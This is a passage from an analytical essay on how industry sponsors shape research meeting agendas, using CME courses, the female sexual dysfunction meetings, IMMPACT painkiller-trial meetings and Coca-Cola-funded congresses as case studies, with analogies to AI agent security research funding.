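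In a talk summarized in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero said that comparisons of company-funded and independent research show that funding bias exists but do not explain its mechanisms. She lists four points at which bias can enter: the research agenda, methods, conduct and publication. Most such comparisons examine only the last three.

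### Which subjects get a meeting at all

Accreditors have traditionally asked whether each course is balanced. Van Harrison, who ran the University of Michigan's office for continuing medical education, argued that this misses a second form of bias, in the choice of topics. American Medical News (2004) reported his explanation that organizers hold more courses on diseases treated by high-profit drugs because they can get company money for them, and that speakers on those subjects are easier to find because they earn higher fees. Even if every course were fair, the overall program would still lean toward conditions with expensive treatments. Similarly, a security field could have many excellent meetings on filters and none on when not to deploy an agent.

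The closest test of this idea is in Katz, Goldfinger and Fletcher (2002). *Academia-industry collaboration in continuing medical education* describes Pri-Med, a series of conferences for primary care clinicians that Harvard Medical School developed with M/C Communications. Each conference included a three-day Harvard course, with content chosen by a faculty committee free of commercial influence, and separate symposia funded by drug companies. Over four conferences, the Harvard course had 221 talks on 133 topics, and the companies funded 103 symposia on 30 topics. Most of those 30 topics were linked to a recently approved product that the funder made.

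Part of the difference arises because the Harvard course had 221 talks and the company symposia had 103. A random sample of 103 Harvard talks would cover between 62 and 84 topics on average, depending on how the talks were spread over the 133 topics. The company symposia covered 30, so they were at least twice as concentrated even after adjusting for the number of talks.

This result is unusually relevant because the two parts had the same audience, in the same city and week, and differed only in who controlled the program. Industry money paid for both parts, reaching Harvard through M/C Communications as an educational grant pooled from several companies. The narrowing therefore seems to come with control over the subject rather than with the money itself, which is a reason to distinguish the host from the sponsor when studying AI security meetings.

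The comparison has limits. The researchers were describing a program that Harvard had helped create, and Harvard had an interest in concluding that its own separation of money from content worked. Nobody had asked the companies to cover all of primary care, and a company with one slot at a conference might reasonably have talked about what it knew best, especially if the Harvard course was already covering the rest. The symposia's narrow focus would do no harm if doctors also attended the Harvard course, but it would matter if company symposia were the only meetings available.

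### Reviews that found no evidence

ACCME, the accrediting body, has twice asked whether company money biases courses, and both times the reviewers found the evidence insufficient. In a 2008 review commissioned by ACCME, Ronald Cervero and Jiang He of the University of Georgia found "no evidence to support or refute" the claim, according to the medical marketing trade magazine MM+M (2008). ACCME had a conflict of interest because it oversees a system in which companies spent $1.2 billion in 2007.

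Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased* (2008) examines how the reviewers reached this conclusion despite Bowman's two studies. Cervero and He started from about 2,000 articles and kept ten. One of them, Wazana's review of 29 studies of doctors' dealings with drug companies, concluded that these dealings affect prescribing. Cervero and He replied that none of the 29 had measured whether patients did better or worse. They discounted Bowman and Pearle's results partly because the accrediting body had since tightened its rules, so some of the suggested explanations no longer applied.

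The point about patients is true, but it doesn't address whether companies influence doctors. If doctors switch to an equivalent drug because its maker paid for a course, the company has influenced them even if no patient is harmed. Likewise, an industry-hosted meeting can steer a security agenda without making its priorities worse.

The point about the rules is stronger. Carlat Psychiatry Blog concedes that company representatives can no longer approach doctors during an accredited course, but adds that the other four explanations remain possible, including follow-up visits and speakers who favor the sponsor's drug. Bowman's speakers, after all, were already working under guidelines against bias.

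ACCME also funded the updated review, Cervero and Gaines's *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*, which reached the same conclusion. Policy & Medicine's *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME* (2014) quotes Cervero as saying that evidence of a bad effect would be more prescriptions for the company that had supported the course, and that nothing had documented this. Bowman and Pearle had reported almost exactly that in 1988, though their study had the weaknesses described above. Cervero's claim is easier to defend if it covers only courses under the current rules, since nobody appears to have repeated the study under them.

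The American Medical Association's *Financial Relationships with Industry in Continuing Medical Education* (2022) includes a 2011 report by its ethics council, which also concluded that the data neither support nor disprove an influence. The council didn't think this settled what doctors should do. It argued that patients have to trust their doctors, and that the appearance of bias can damage that trust as much as actual bias.

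"Insufficient" is a fair description of the evidence on today's accredited courses. Some defenders of company funding mistakenly read it as a finding that sponsors have no effect.

### What attendees notice

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from participants' ratings. Steven Kawczak and William Carey of the Cleveland Clinic analyzed ratings of 346 of the clinic's educational activities in 2007, which had 95,429 participants. About 70% of participants filled in the form, which asked whether the activity was "satisfactorily free from commercial bias." Policy & Medicine's *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference* reports that 98% said yes for activities without company money, 98.5% for those with one sponsor and 98.3% for those with several.

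*Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result from 213 live programs at the University of California, San Francisco. At the median program, 97% of respondents saw no commercial bias, and the figure did not vary with the share of costs that companies had paid. The researchers' index of programs' risk of bias also failed to predict the ratings.

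*Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, a much larger study of online courses, did find a very small difference. Over a million physicians filled in a survey after a course, and 0.84% of those who took a company-supported course perceived bias, compared with 0.48% of those who took other courses. That is a relative increase of 75%, but fewer than four extra complaints per thousand physicians.

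Given these ratings, blatant advertising cannot have been common in the Cleveland Clinic's company-funded courses. If a quarter of those courses had been slanted, and one in twenty of their participants had noticed and said so, the share of satisfied participants would have been about 1.25 percentage points lower than at other courses. It was a third to half a point higher. If only one participant in a hundred had noticed, though, the share would have fallen by a quarter of a point, which other differences between courses could easily have hidden.

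Few participants would probably notice bias, because each hears one version of a course and can't know what a different sponsor's version would have included. Someone at Bowman's second course would have needed some idea of how much attention one drug should get to realize that 60% was a lot. The question's wording doesn't help, since it asks for a yes or no on whether the course was *satisfactorily* free of bias. Steinman told American Medical News (2010) that bias can be subtle or even subconscious, and that his participants might not have been able to see it.

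Attendee ratings are least useful for judging the choice of topics. Attendees at Pri-Med rated both the Harvard course and the company symposia highly, although the Harvard course covered 133 topics and the symposia covered 30. The individual sessions probably were good, but the form asked about the sessions people attended, so the ratings did not account for the topics the symposia left out.

People also judge influence on themselves differently from influence on others. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed 105 of the 117 first- and second-year residents in a hospital training program. Sixty-one percent said that contact with drug companies and their promotions did not influence their prescribing, but only 16% believed that other physicians were unaffected. The survey doesn't show whether the residents underestimated the influence on themselves or overestimated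 it on others. It covered only one program and asked about gifts and promotions in general. Orlowski and Wateska's doctors also expected no effect, but use of both drugs then more than doubled. Together, the two studies suggest that the error is at least partly in how people judge themselves.

The same split appears in opinions about courses. *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says* (Krupa, 2011) describes a survey of 770 physicians and other health professionals. Nearly 90% thought that company funding creates the potential for bias, but only 15% wanted to eliminate the funding. These answers are compatible with the course ratings, because a course can have the potential for bias without being biased. Still, it is a little odd that so many people see a risk and so few can point to an instance.

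Surveying the guests would therefore be a poor check on the host of a research meeting. If the filter company asked its forty researchers whether the discussion was fair, they would probably say yes, and they might be right about the discussion. But if the company invited them because they work on filters, a list with six filter items would also look normal to them.

### Where these studies fall among the six steps

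The Pri-Med comparison, Harrison's argument and the tobacco symposia's neglect of health effects bear on the first step, choosing the subject. The tobacco study also bears on the second, the guest list. Bowman's count of mentions belongs with the fourth step because it shows what speakers said once the subject was fixed, and the studies of published symposia belong with the fifth. No study here examines a circulated starting list or a scoring rule, because these meetings did not rank anything. The prescribing studies cover the period after the meeting, where the sixth step would fall, but they track what doctors did with existing drugs, not whether anyone funded or began different research.

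Most of this evidence therefore concerns how a meeting treats a product rather than which problem the meeting is about. The drugs in Bowman's courses did roughly the same job, so a sponsor could gain only at the expense of a rival manufacturer. If the pattern carries over, speakers at the filter company's meeting would mention its filter more often and more favorably than competing filters. That would be a minor distortion for the field. The choice between filters and defenses that nobody sells is more important. It is more like the choice between a blood pressure drug and eating less salt, which a course on calcium channel blockers has already made by its choice of topic.

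## Internal documents from industry-funded meetings

The people who choose a meeting's topic rarely explain in public what they passed over. In three cases, however, outsiders obtained some of their emails and invitations: a series of meetings that defined female sexual dysfunction, private meetings on how to test painkillers, and an exercise congress that Coca-Cola sponsored. These documents let us follow a host's or sponsor's actions step by step, which comparisons of finished courses don't allow.

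### Defining female sexual dysfunction

Pfizer launched the impotence drug Viagra in 1998 and sold $1.5 billion of it in 2001. To build a similar market among women, a company first needed a disease for its drug to treat. In *The making of a disease* (2003), the journalist Ray Moynihan explained that credible trials require a clearly defined diagnosis with measurable characteristics. He reported that drug companies had funded a series of meetings over six years to write such a definition, and that their representatives had attended some of them.

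In 1997 Raymond Rosen, a psychologist and Pfizer consultant, invited researchers to Cape Cod, Massachusetts, to discuss research on women's sexual problems. The Seattle Times' *Clash over "little blue pill" for women* (2005) quotes his email, which said that drug companies were paying for the whole meeting and that "approximately half of the audience will be pharmaceutical representatives." He had invited only investigators who had worked with the industry or had a special interest in doing so. A therapist who traced most sexual problems to stress or a bad relationship would have had little reason to work with drug companies, so this rule would have excluded most such people even though it was not based on their views. Rosen was open about the arrangement, and a meeting meant to bring academics and companies together does need people who want to cooperate.

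In October 1998, 19 experts met in Boston to write a new definition. The American Foundation for Urologic Disease hosted the meeting, and eight drug companies sponsored it. Eighteen of the experts had financial ties to drug companies, and only two were gynecologists. How suspicious that is depends on how common such ties were among qualified researchers. If half had them, a random draw of 19 would include 18 or more with ties about once in 26,000 tries. If nine in ten had them, it would happen 42% of the time. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, and The Seattle Times doesn't report who picked the experts.

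The group started from the categories in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which covered problems with desire, arousal, orgasm and pain, and added "personal distress" as a requirement. Critics thought this would encourage drug sales by undermining women's confidence in their sex lives. By itself, though, the requirement shrinks the market, because a woman who doesn't mind her lack of interest in sex no longer has a disorder. The sponsors didn't get the widest possible definition, but they got one that a company could use. When Procter & Gamble asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve Intrinsa, a testosterone patch, it described the condition as a decline in desire that reduces satisfying encounters and causes personal distress.

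The number that made the condition famous came from outside these meetings. *Sexual dysfunction in the United States* (February 1999), by the sociologist Edward Laumann, Rosen and a colleague, found that 43% of women had some sexual dysfunction. According to HealthDay's *Female Sexual Dysfunction* (2003), women answered seven questions about problems such as pain, anxiety about performance and lack of desire, and a yes to any one counted as dysfunction. This kind of rule produces a high total from low individual rates. If each problem affected 8% of women, independently of the others, 44% of women would have at least one. Real problems overlap, so the separate rates must have been higher. A yes counted whether or not the problem distressed the woman, so the Boston definition would probably have given a lower total.

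Companies probably did not influence the 43% figure itself. The data came from a 1992 survey, years before Viagra, and Laumann said that the federal government and a philanthropic organization had funded the study. The researchers warned that their result was "not equivalent to clinical diagnosis," a caveat that people regularly overlooked, according to The Independent's *Drug firms accused of 'inventing' disease*. However, Pfizer had paid both Laumann and Rosen to review data from its Viagra trials. They disclosed this, but the journal failed to print it, as California Healthline's *JAMA* reported. The industry could still repeat the number without the caveat, which is close to the selective sharing in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

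Rosemary Basson and Sandra Leiblum, who co-chaired the definitions committee, objected to Moynihan's account in a letter also headed *The making of a disease* (Basson and Leiblum, 2003). They wrote that the committee was unpaid and had adjusted existing definitions without creating new disorders. They argued that the definitions were becoming less medical because a diagnosis now had to take account of psychological and interpersonal causes. They added that industry money supported research on how chemotherapy and pelvic surgery affect sexual response. Neither woman promoted the condition uncritically. Moynihan had quoted Leiblum as saying that dissatisfaction with sex doesn't mean a woman has a disease, and Basson told The Seattle Times that some of the group's decisions were "against people's philosophies." Murphy and colleagues' advice to publish the spread of opinion is meant for cases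 like this.

Others defended the condition as real. A Pfizer spokesman said the idea that it was made up insulted the women who suffer from it. Sandy Goldbeck-Wood, a specialist in psychosexual medicine, argued more convincingly in Live Science's *Drug Companies Hype 'Female Sexual Dysfunction,' Author Claims* that women who have struggled to ask for help will not welcome the advice that doctors should leave them alone. Company money can draw attention to a problem that deserves it, even if it then favors one kind of remedy.

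The critics' case has grown stronger in some respects since 2003. Moynihan (2010), in *Merging of marketing and medical science*, found that company employees had worked with paid experts to develop female sexual dysfunction as a condition and had run surveys to portray it as widespread. The psychologist Leonore Tiefer (2006), in *Female Sexual Dysfunction*, called it a textbook case of disease mongering, which means trying to persuade healthy people that they are sick. She is a party to the dispute because she had led the campaign against the diagnosis. Moynihan and Mintzes (2010), in *Not Tonight?*, quote a drug company manager who hoped to speed up "disease development," though she may only have meant that a company can't test a drug for a condition nobody has defined.

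It is harder to say what would have happened without the meetings. *Contested psychiatric ontology and feminist critique* reports that the phrase "female sexual dysfunction" appeared in journals from 1977 onward. There were about six uses in the 1970s, six in the 1980s, and more than 500 from the 1990s onward, with a jump around the time of Viagra's approval. The companies therefore didn't invent the term, and Viagra's success would have drawn researchers to the subject even if nobody had paid for a meeting. The meetings more likely affected who wrote the definition and how soon.

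At a later conference, a safeguard against industry influence worked at first and then weakened. In June 2003 more than 1,000 people met in Paris, where a committee was to define the condition and recommend treatments. Three makers of impotence drugs largely funded the conference and paid $1,600 travel stipends to about 200 experts. The organizer, Saad Khoury, knew this could undermine trust in the results, so he required the experts to grade the evidence behind each recommendation from A to D. All five recommendations for drug treatment got a C or lower. The final text appeared a year later in a journal edited by Irwin Goldstein, a urologist who had consulted for Pfizer on Viagra. Khoury said the panel had by then also used expert opinion to refine its recommendations, and the text called for investigational use of testosterone and Viagra-type drugs.

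Weak evidence is a good reason to run trials, so the C grades don't contradict that call. But the grades measure how much people know about a treatment, and a panel setting a research agenda also has to choose which treatments to study first. Grading drug treatments would not have stopped the panel from neglecting research on relationships, for example. The definition also didn't guarantee sales. In December 2004 the FDA's advisers judged Intrinsa marginally effective and voted unanimously against approving it because its long-term risks were unknown.

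### Paying to discuss how to test painkillers

IMMPACT, the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials, wrote recommendations on how to test painkillers. Two professors, Dennis Turk at the University of Washington and Robert Dworkin at the University of Rochester, ran its meetings from 2002. Drug companies paid to attend, and officials from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also attended. In the terms used here, the professors were hosts and the companies were sponsors who also attended. FDA officials who regulated painkillers were co-designers because they sat on the steering committee.

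The arrangement became public in 2013, after the lawyer Craig Mayton obtained hundreds of emails from the University of Washington. The Washington Post's *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* (2013) reported that companies paid as much as $25,000 for a meeting. The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel put the top fee at $35,000.

Much of the suspicion fell on a trial design called enriched enrollment. In an ordinary trial, researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo and compare their pain. In the usual enriched trial, everyone first takes the drug for a few weeks. Patients who get too little relief, or can't tolerate the side effects, drop out. The researchers then randomly switch half of the remaining patients to a placebo.

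A hypothetical example shows why a company would want this. Suppose a painkiller lowers pain by 3 points on a ten-point scale for 40% of patients and does nothing for the others, and scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

- An ordinary trial would find an average benefit of 1.2 points. It would need about 68 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or 136 in all.
- An enriched trial whose first stage picked out exactly the right patients would find a benefit of 3 points. It would need about 11 in each group, and the company would have to start with only 55 patients to end up with those 22.

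Defenders of such designs worry about what Dworkin and Turk called "false negatives," trials that miss a drug's real benefits. The drug in the example would help 40% of patients a lot, but it could easily fail a small ordinary trial. Doctors also take patients off painkillers that don't work, so the first stage resembles normal practice.

The objection is that the enriched trial tests only whether the drug keeps working for people it already suits, not how likely it is to suit the next patient. The final comparison leaves out people who quit because of side effects. If the drug is an opioid, patients who switch to a placebo may also go through withdrawal, which would make the drug look better than it is. Kivela (2014) wrote in *Critics of Zohydro ER Approval Suspect Conflict of Interest with Pharmaceutical Industry* that the design made it much easier for companies to prove their medications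 safe and effective. Experts at a meeting could reasonably have supported or opposed the design.

The emails are mostly about money. PharmaGossip's *What price influence?* (2013) reprints the full Post story, which quotes a July 2003 email from Dworkin to Turk. A representative of the drug company Eli Lilly had balked at a $20,000 fee, and Dworkin wrote that the companies were getting a great deal for very little, including "impact on FDA thinking." Another representative, on hearing that ten companies had signed up at $25,000 each, asked whether it cost $250,000 to hold a meeting in Washington. Dworkin later said that a meeting could cost as much as $150,000. That would have left $100,000, which matches the most that he and Turk received per meeting for their research accounts, up to $50,000 each, though these figures may come from different meetings. The professors said the money went to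 research assistants, expenses and a small share of faculty time.

Dworkin's remark about FDA thinking is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was defending his price to his co-organizer, and people who sell access tend to think it is valuable. The remark does show what he believed the companies were buying. Bob Rappaport, the chief of the FDA's painkiller division, is a better witness. He titled his 2007 presentation on the group "The Impact of IMMPACT" and recognized its influence on the agency. But most of the group's members came from outside the companies, and Rappaport could have learned from those members.

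IMMPACT's published attendance list for its June 2009 meeting has 34 names, only five of them under "industry." The others were nine government officials, two patient representatives, the two chairs, and 16 people under "Academia and Related Participants." Four of those 16 listed affiliations with research or consulting firms, including Covance, which runs trials for drug companies. Even if we count these four as industry, about a quarter of the attendees came from companies, compared with half at Cape Cod. The published emails don't include a rule like Rosen's for choosing the academics.

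An NIH official warned the organizers that outsiders might see the meetings as a "pay to play process" and suggested opening them to all interested parties on the NIH campus. Dworkin replied that it was difficult to imagine "how an open meeting would develop consensus recommendations." Small groups do agree on a text more easily, but consensus is also easier to reach when people who would object are absent. The group did post its meeting presentations online, and Dworkin said he knew of no published criticism of its guidelines.

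In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Reports*, the FDA said it was "unaware of any improprieties" and that its staff had recently discussed trial design in general, not particular products. An FDA deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, told the Post that the agency's transparency rules didn't apply because the group was private. The point about products doesn't answer the charge here, because an easier test helps every company that makes painkillers, so none of them needs to mention its own. It would be a good answer to the kind of charge Bowman's study raised, that a sponsor's drug got more attention than its rivals. Having many rival sponsors in the room also provided no balance on this question, since they all stood to benefit from an easier test.

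The documents don't establish whether the meetings led the FDA to accept enriched enrollment. Kivela reports this only as an allegation, while WORLD's *Pills and bills* relays the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel's conclusion that IMMPACT influenced the approach. No company asks for the design in the emails quoted by the Post. Two senators, Joe Manchin and David Vitter, suspected that the meetings had influenced the approval of Zohydro, a controversial opioid. *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that they asked the University of Rochester for lists of payments and attendees. Those lists might show who had access, but not what the FDA would have done without the meetings.

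Paying to attend a meeting with regulators is common. Gaffney (2013), in *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?*, pointed out that Manchin's request for records of every payment over $1,000 would presumably cover nearly every major conference FDA staff attend. One such conference charged up to $2,595. IMMPACT charged about ten times as much for a meeting of 30 to 40 people, and its small size was probably much of what the companies were paying for.

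### Coca-Cola at a congress on exercise

The third case returns to Coca-Cola, which had an interest in blaming obesity on a lack of exercise. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) examines five email exchanges between Rhona Applebaum, then the company's chief health and science officer, and researchers it had funded. The exchanges came from 36,931 pages that US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, obtained from public universities. They concern the 2012 congress in Sydney, to which Coca-Cola gave 100,000 Australian dollars, and the 2014 congress in Rio de Janeiro, to which it gave about 249,000 US dollars.

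In a memo that Applebaum shared in November 2012, Coca-Cola denied any involvement in the agenda, topics or speakers. Yet in February of that year she had encouraged two professors, Kenneth Fox and Steven Blair, to submit abstracts on changing behavior and on energy balance (calories eaten versus calories burned). Both gave talks on those topics. Before the 2014 congress, she suggested a session on how studies of body weight and mortality neglect physical activity, and asked researchers for ideas about individual behavior and motivation. Pedro Hallal, who chaired the congress, then wrote that he and Applebaum had decided by phone to hold a 90-minute session, "as part of our sponsorship agreement," with four or five speakers on ISCOLE, a childhood obesity study that Coca-Cola funded.

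Hallal's email is the strongest single document in the three cases because in it the person who ran the program ties a session to a payment. Applebaum's suggestions to Blair and Fox are weaker evidence. Blair later co-founded a Coca-Cola-funded network on energy balance, and someone with his interests might well have given the same talk without the suggestion. That would be a selection effect, like the drug companies' funding of Morganroth.

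*Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* (Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues, 2023) quotes another email about the 2012 congress. In it, Applebaum told researchers that sponsorship had given the company two panels, which it had no part in designing "other than suggesting a topic area." She seems to have meant this as reassurance, but choosing the subject is the first of the six steps, and it limits what a panel can discuss.

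In the company's defense, the congress was about physical activity, and no sponsor would have turned it into a meeting about soda. Coca-Cola probably had more influence through its choice of which events to fund. Gunnarsson and colleagues used the emails to identify 239 events held between 2009 and 2018, and found that the company had funded 158 of them. Of those, 38 concerned obesity in general, 34 physical activity, 21 nutrition and nine sweeteners. The only one on a soda tax appears to be a private forum in Colombia about the tax's harms. The mix looks lopsided, but we can't tell what the company favored without knowing which requests it turned down.

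Conference programs would have revealed only part of this. Coca-Cola paid the organizers directly at 28 of the events, supported 70 through other organizations and paid speakers at 60. Gunnarsson and colleagues found no disclosure of the speakers' funding in the programs. The main sponsor of the 2012 congress was nominally the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which Coca-Cola had set up and Applebaum headed. In 2015, Coca-Cola paid $30,000 to be keynote sponsor of another event and got to select a keynote speaker.

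Sometimes the organizers acted first. A section of The Obesity Society asked its president to seek industry money, and she wrote to Coca-Cola, which agreed to cover expenses for selected researchers. Gunnarsson and colleagues also mention a Brazilian conference that canceled a debate on childhood obesity because the organizers feared it would deter sponsors. No company had to ask for the cancellation, so a search of the sponsors' emails would have found nothing.

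Gary Ruskin of US Right to Know co-wrote both studies, and they draw on overlapping records, so they are not independent. Anyone can check the quoted emails, but that such events are marketing tools is the researchers' interpretation.

### What the companies gained, and at which step

| Step | Female sexual dysfunction | IMMPACT | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subject | Pfizer consultant proposed research on women's sexual problems | Two professors chose trial methods | Company suggested panel topics |
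| 2. Guests | Rosen invited only researchers interested in working with industry | Companies bought seats; officials attended free | Company paid speakers and their travel |
| 3. Starting list | Existing psychiatric categories | Nothing in the published emails | Topic ideas sent before abstracts were due |
| 4. Discussion or scoring | Experts added distress in 1998 and graded evidence in 2003 | Closed meetings aimed at consensus | Nothing in the published emails |
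| 5. Report | Final text went beyond the graded evidence | Some papers had FDA and company co-authors | Company asked some speakers to do media interviews |
| 6. What followed | At least 25 drugs in development by 2005 | FDA accepted enriched enrollment; the link is alleged | Company funded studies of exercise and obesity |

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Nobody has published a record of how the Boston experts voted or how an IMMPACT discussion went, and in the quoted emails no company tells a researcher what to conclude.

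The companies stood to gain a disease definition, a test and an explanation of obesity. None of these is a product, so Bowman's method of counting how often speakers name a drug would have missed all three. Security has close equivalents. Without anyone mentioning the company's filter, the filter company's meeting might agree on a benchmark that measures the share of malicious messages a defense blocks. A filter would score well on it. An inbox agent that reads every message but cannot send mail would score zero, even though a malicious message could not make it forward the contracts.

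### Which meetings leave a public record

These cases became public because a journalist, a lawyer and a campaign group went looking, usually where they already suspected something. The cases show that sponsors sometimes obtain sessions, seats and favorable guest lists, but not how often, because nobody has searched the files of ordinary meetings in the same way. If documents became public for 3% of steered meetings, for example, three public cases would suggest about 100 steered meetings in total. That could be 10% of 1,000 industry-funded meetings or 1% of 10,000, and the emails don't show which is closer.

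The share of events that Coca-Cola funded, 158 of 239, is no better as an estimate of how common such funding is. US Right to Know chose institutions whose researchers had acknowledged corporate funding or were known to work with industry, so a high share was almost inevitable. The records also come only from public universities, because disclosure laws largely don't cover private ones. That matters because Coca-Cola treated the two differently. When a professor asked about a speaking fee, Applebaum answered that the company could pay him if he worked at a private university, but at a public one it would give his department an unrestricted grant.

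Gunnarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their documents are incomplete and that they did not observe whether attempts to influence agendas succeeded. Much also happens outside email. Hallal and Applebaum settled the ISCOLE session by phone, and a record exists only because Hallal wrote to a colleague afterwards. Emails that show no attempt at influence are therefore weak evidence that a host had no influence.

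The published excerpts could also overstate industry influence, because journalists and campaigners quote the most striking lines, and the hundreds of IMMPACT emails must include many routine ones about logistics. Someone could correct for both biases by requesting the planning records of a random sample of meetings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. For a meeting at an AI company's own offices, the request would have to go to guests from public universities and government agencies, who would have the invitation and any starting list but not the host's discussion of whom to leave out.

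## Counts of what gets studied in health research and cybersecurity

A sponsor's emails can show that it obtained a particular session, but not whether a whole field leans toward its sponsors' interests. To find that out, researchers sort hundreds of studies by topic and funder and check whether the two are related.

In 2018 Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero published a scoping review, meaning a survey of what research exists on a question, about companies' influence on research agendas. They searched three databases for studies published up to September 2017, in any field and of any design. They left out opinion pieces and studies that dealt only with industry's effect on methods or results. As University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) reports, 36 articles remained:

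- Nineteen found that industry tends to favor questions about products, processes or activities that companies can sell.
- Seven analyzed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries.
- Ten asked researchers about their own experience of industry money.

Meetings come up only in the documents. Fabbri told the university that companies spread their agendas by engaging outsiders "through conferences, committees and other joint initiatives." The 19 counts compare topics by sponsor at one point in time. The agreement among so many of them is impressive, but researchers who found no difference between funders might not have described their papers as being about research agendas, so the search could have missed them.

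### Drugs, diets and who pays to test them

Differences between funders are easiest to interpret when everyone is working on the same problems. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine listed 100 priorities for research that compares treatments with each other. Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl (2012), in *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, took the 15 diseases and conditions among the top 25 and found 1,035 US trials on them in a public registry, all registered between 2007 and early 2010. Of these, 231 compared one active treatment with another:

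| Main funder | Trials | Tested a drug or device | Tested a change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 65 | 62 (95%) | 1 (2%) |
| Government | 32 | 12 (38%) | 18 (56%) |
| Nonprofit | 134 | 44 (33%) | 47 (35%) |

If companies had run behavioral trials as often as nonprofits did, they would have run about 23 instead of one. Some of the gap has innocent causes. Companies have to run drug trials to get their drugs approved, and they may concentrate on the conditions for which drugs work best. US law also requires the registration of most drug and device trials but not behavioral ones, so the count could be missing a few company trials. These reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 22 trials.

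Sullenger, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023*, examined 7,673 trials that began in 2023 with at least one US site. Behavioral treatments still featured in only 2.2% of industry trials, compared with 49.2% of NIH trials. Although few industry trials included them, the behavioral share across all funders rose from 19.4% of trials that began in 2018 to 25.8% of those that began in 2023.

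The evidence from food research is less clear. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017), in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, examined 213 randomized trials of diets for obesity from 17 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. They coded whether each trial changed calories, particular nutrients, whole foods or the entire diet, whether it mentioned highly processed food, and whether it dealt with habits such as portion size. They expected food companies to prefer trials of nutrients, which can be added to a product and advertised, and to avoid trials that dealt with processing or habits.

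The comparison covered 24 trials with food-industry money and 127 with other disclosed funding. One of the three predictions clearly held. About a third of the industry trials dealt with eating habits, compared with two thirds of the others (P ≈ 0.002). Two thirds of the industry trials focused on nutrients, as predicted, but the overall difference in what the two groups studied could have been due to chance (P = 0.08). The groups differed little on processed food, which 6 of the 24 industry trials and 40 of the other 127 mentioned. Only two of the 213 trials looked at a whole diet, such as the Mediterranean diet. Industry money can't be the main reason for that, since other funders rarely paid for such trials either.

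A companion paper by Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017) covered 121 cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning them a diet. It found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest. This is weak evidence that funders don't matter, because only about ten of the studies disclosed food-industry money. If 35% of industry-funded studies examined nutrients, compared with 17% of the others, a test with ten industry-funded studies would detect the difference about a quarter of the time.

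Because authors don't always disclose who paid, Fabbri, Bero and another colleague also started from what food companies said they had funded. Of ten large companies, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research center owned by Mars gave enough detail. The University of Sydney reports that over 40% of the resulting papers focused on physical activity. Coca-Cola funded nearly all of these. Of its 180 papers, 82 concerned physical activity and only 22 concerned nutrients. Of the 24 papers that Mars funded, 23 concerned nutrients and one concerned physical activity.

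Each company funded research on the subject that suited it, so an average for "the food industry" would describe neither company accurately. The coding rule used here avoids this problem by comparing each agenda with its own host's products, though that leaves fewer items to count.

### The same count from three different histories

Suppose someone counts 100 projects in the security of AI agents. Companies paid for 40 of them, all on filters. Other funders paid for 60, of which 15 are on filters and 45 on defenses that nobody can sell. The contrast between funders is as stark as in the drug trials. Whether the companies reduced the amount of unsellable work depends on what would have happened without them:

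| Without the companies | Unsellable projects without them | Unsellable projects with them |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 researchers would have left the field | 45 | 45 |
| The 40 would have split their work as the others did | 75 | 45 |
| The 40 would have left, and public funders would have paid for 30 filter projects themselves | 30 | 45 |

In the second row, the companies drew 30 projects away from defenses that can't be sold. In the third, they freed public money for 15 more projects. The count is the same in all three rows. The rise in behavioral trials between 2018 and 2023 fits the first and third rows somewhat better than the second, but a five-year trend has many causes.

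These project counts also can't show whether meetings affected what got studied, because none of the studies recorded which researchers had attended an industry event. Even proof that company money had redirected 30 projects would not show whether a meeting had contributed.

Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, raise a different problem. A university that works closely with drug companies may pass the companies' priorities on to other universities it collaborates with. If so, researchers without industry money have already absorbed some of industry's agenda, and comparing them with industry-funded researchers will understate steering.

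To look for this, they mapped co-authorship and common terms in 95,415 papers published in 30 leading journals between 1999 and 2018. Companies such as Roche, Merck and Novartis were among the 200 most prominent institutions. About 40% of the most frequent terms came from molecular biology, and about 1% concerned the germs and carriers behind recent epidemics. They concluded that drug companies help set the agenda, but they counted institutions and terms, not funders, and biologists have their own reasons to study molecular biology. The study shows that companies and universities work closely together on similar subjects, but either could have led the other to them.

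### Which attacks security firms write about

Cybersecurity has no registry of trials, so researchers have counted threat reports, the free public accounts of hacking operations that security firms publish. Scholars and officials rely heavily on these reports because there is little other public evidence about state hacking. A skew in the reports could therefore skew what people study.

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, using publishers' websites and lists that the security community maintains. Security firms had published 629 of the reports and independent research centers 71. One of the centers is the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on dissidents and journalists. Maschmeyer and colleagues coded whether each report discussed an attack on civil society,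 such as activists, journalists or nonprofits. They also coded how central that attack was, where the victims were and which government the report blamed.

| Place of civil society in the report | Commercial reports |
|---|---|
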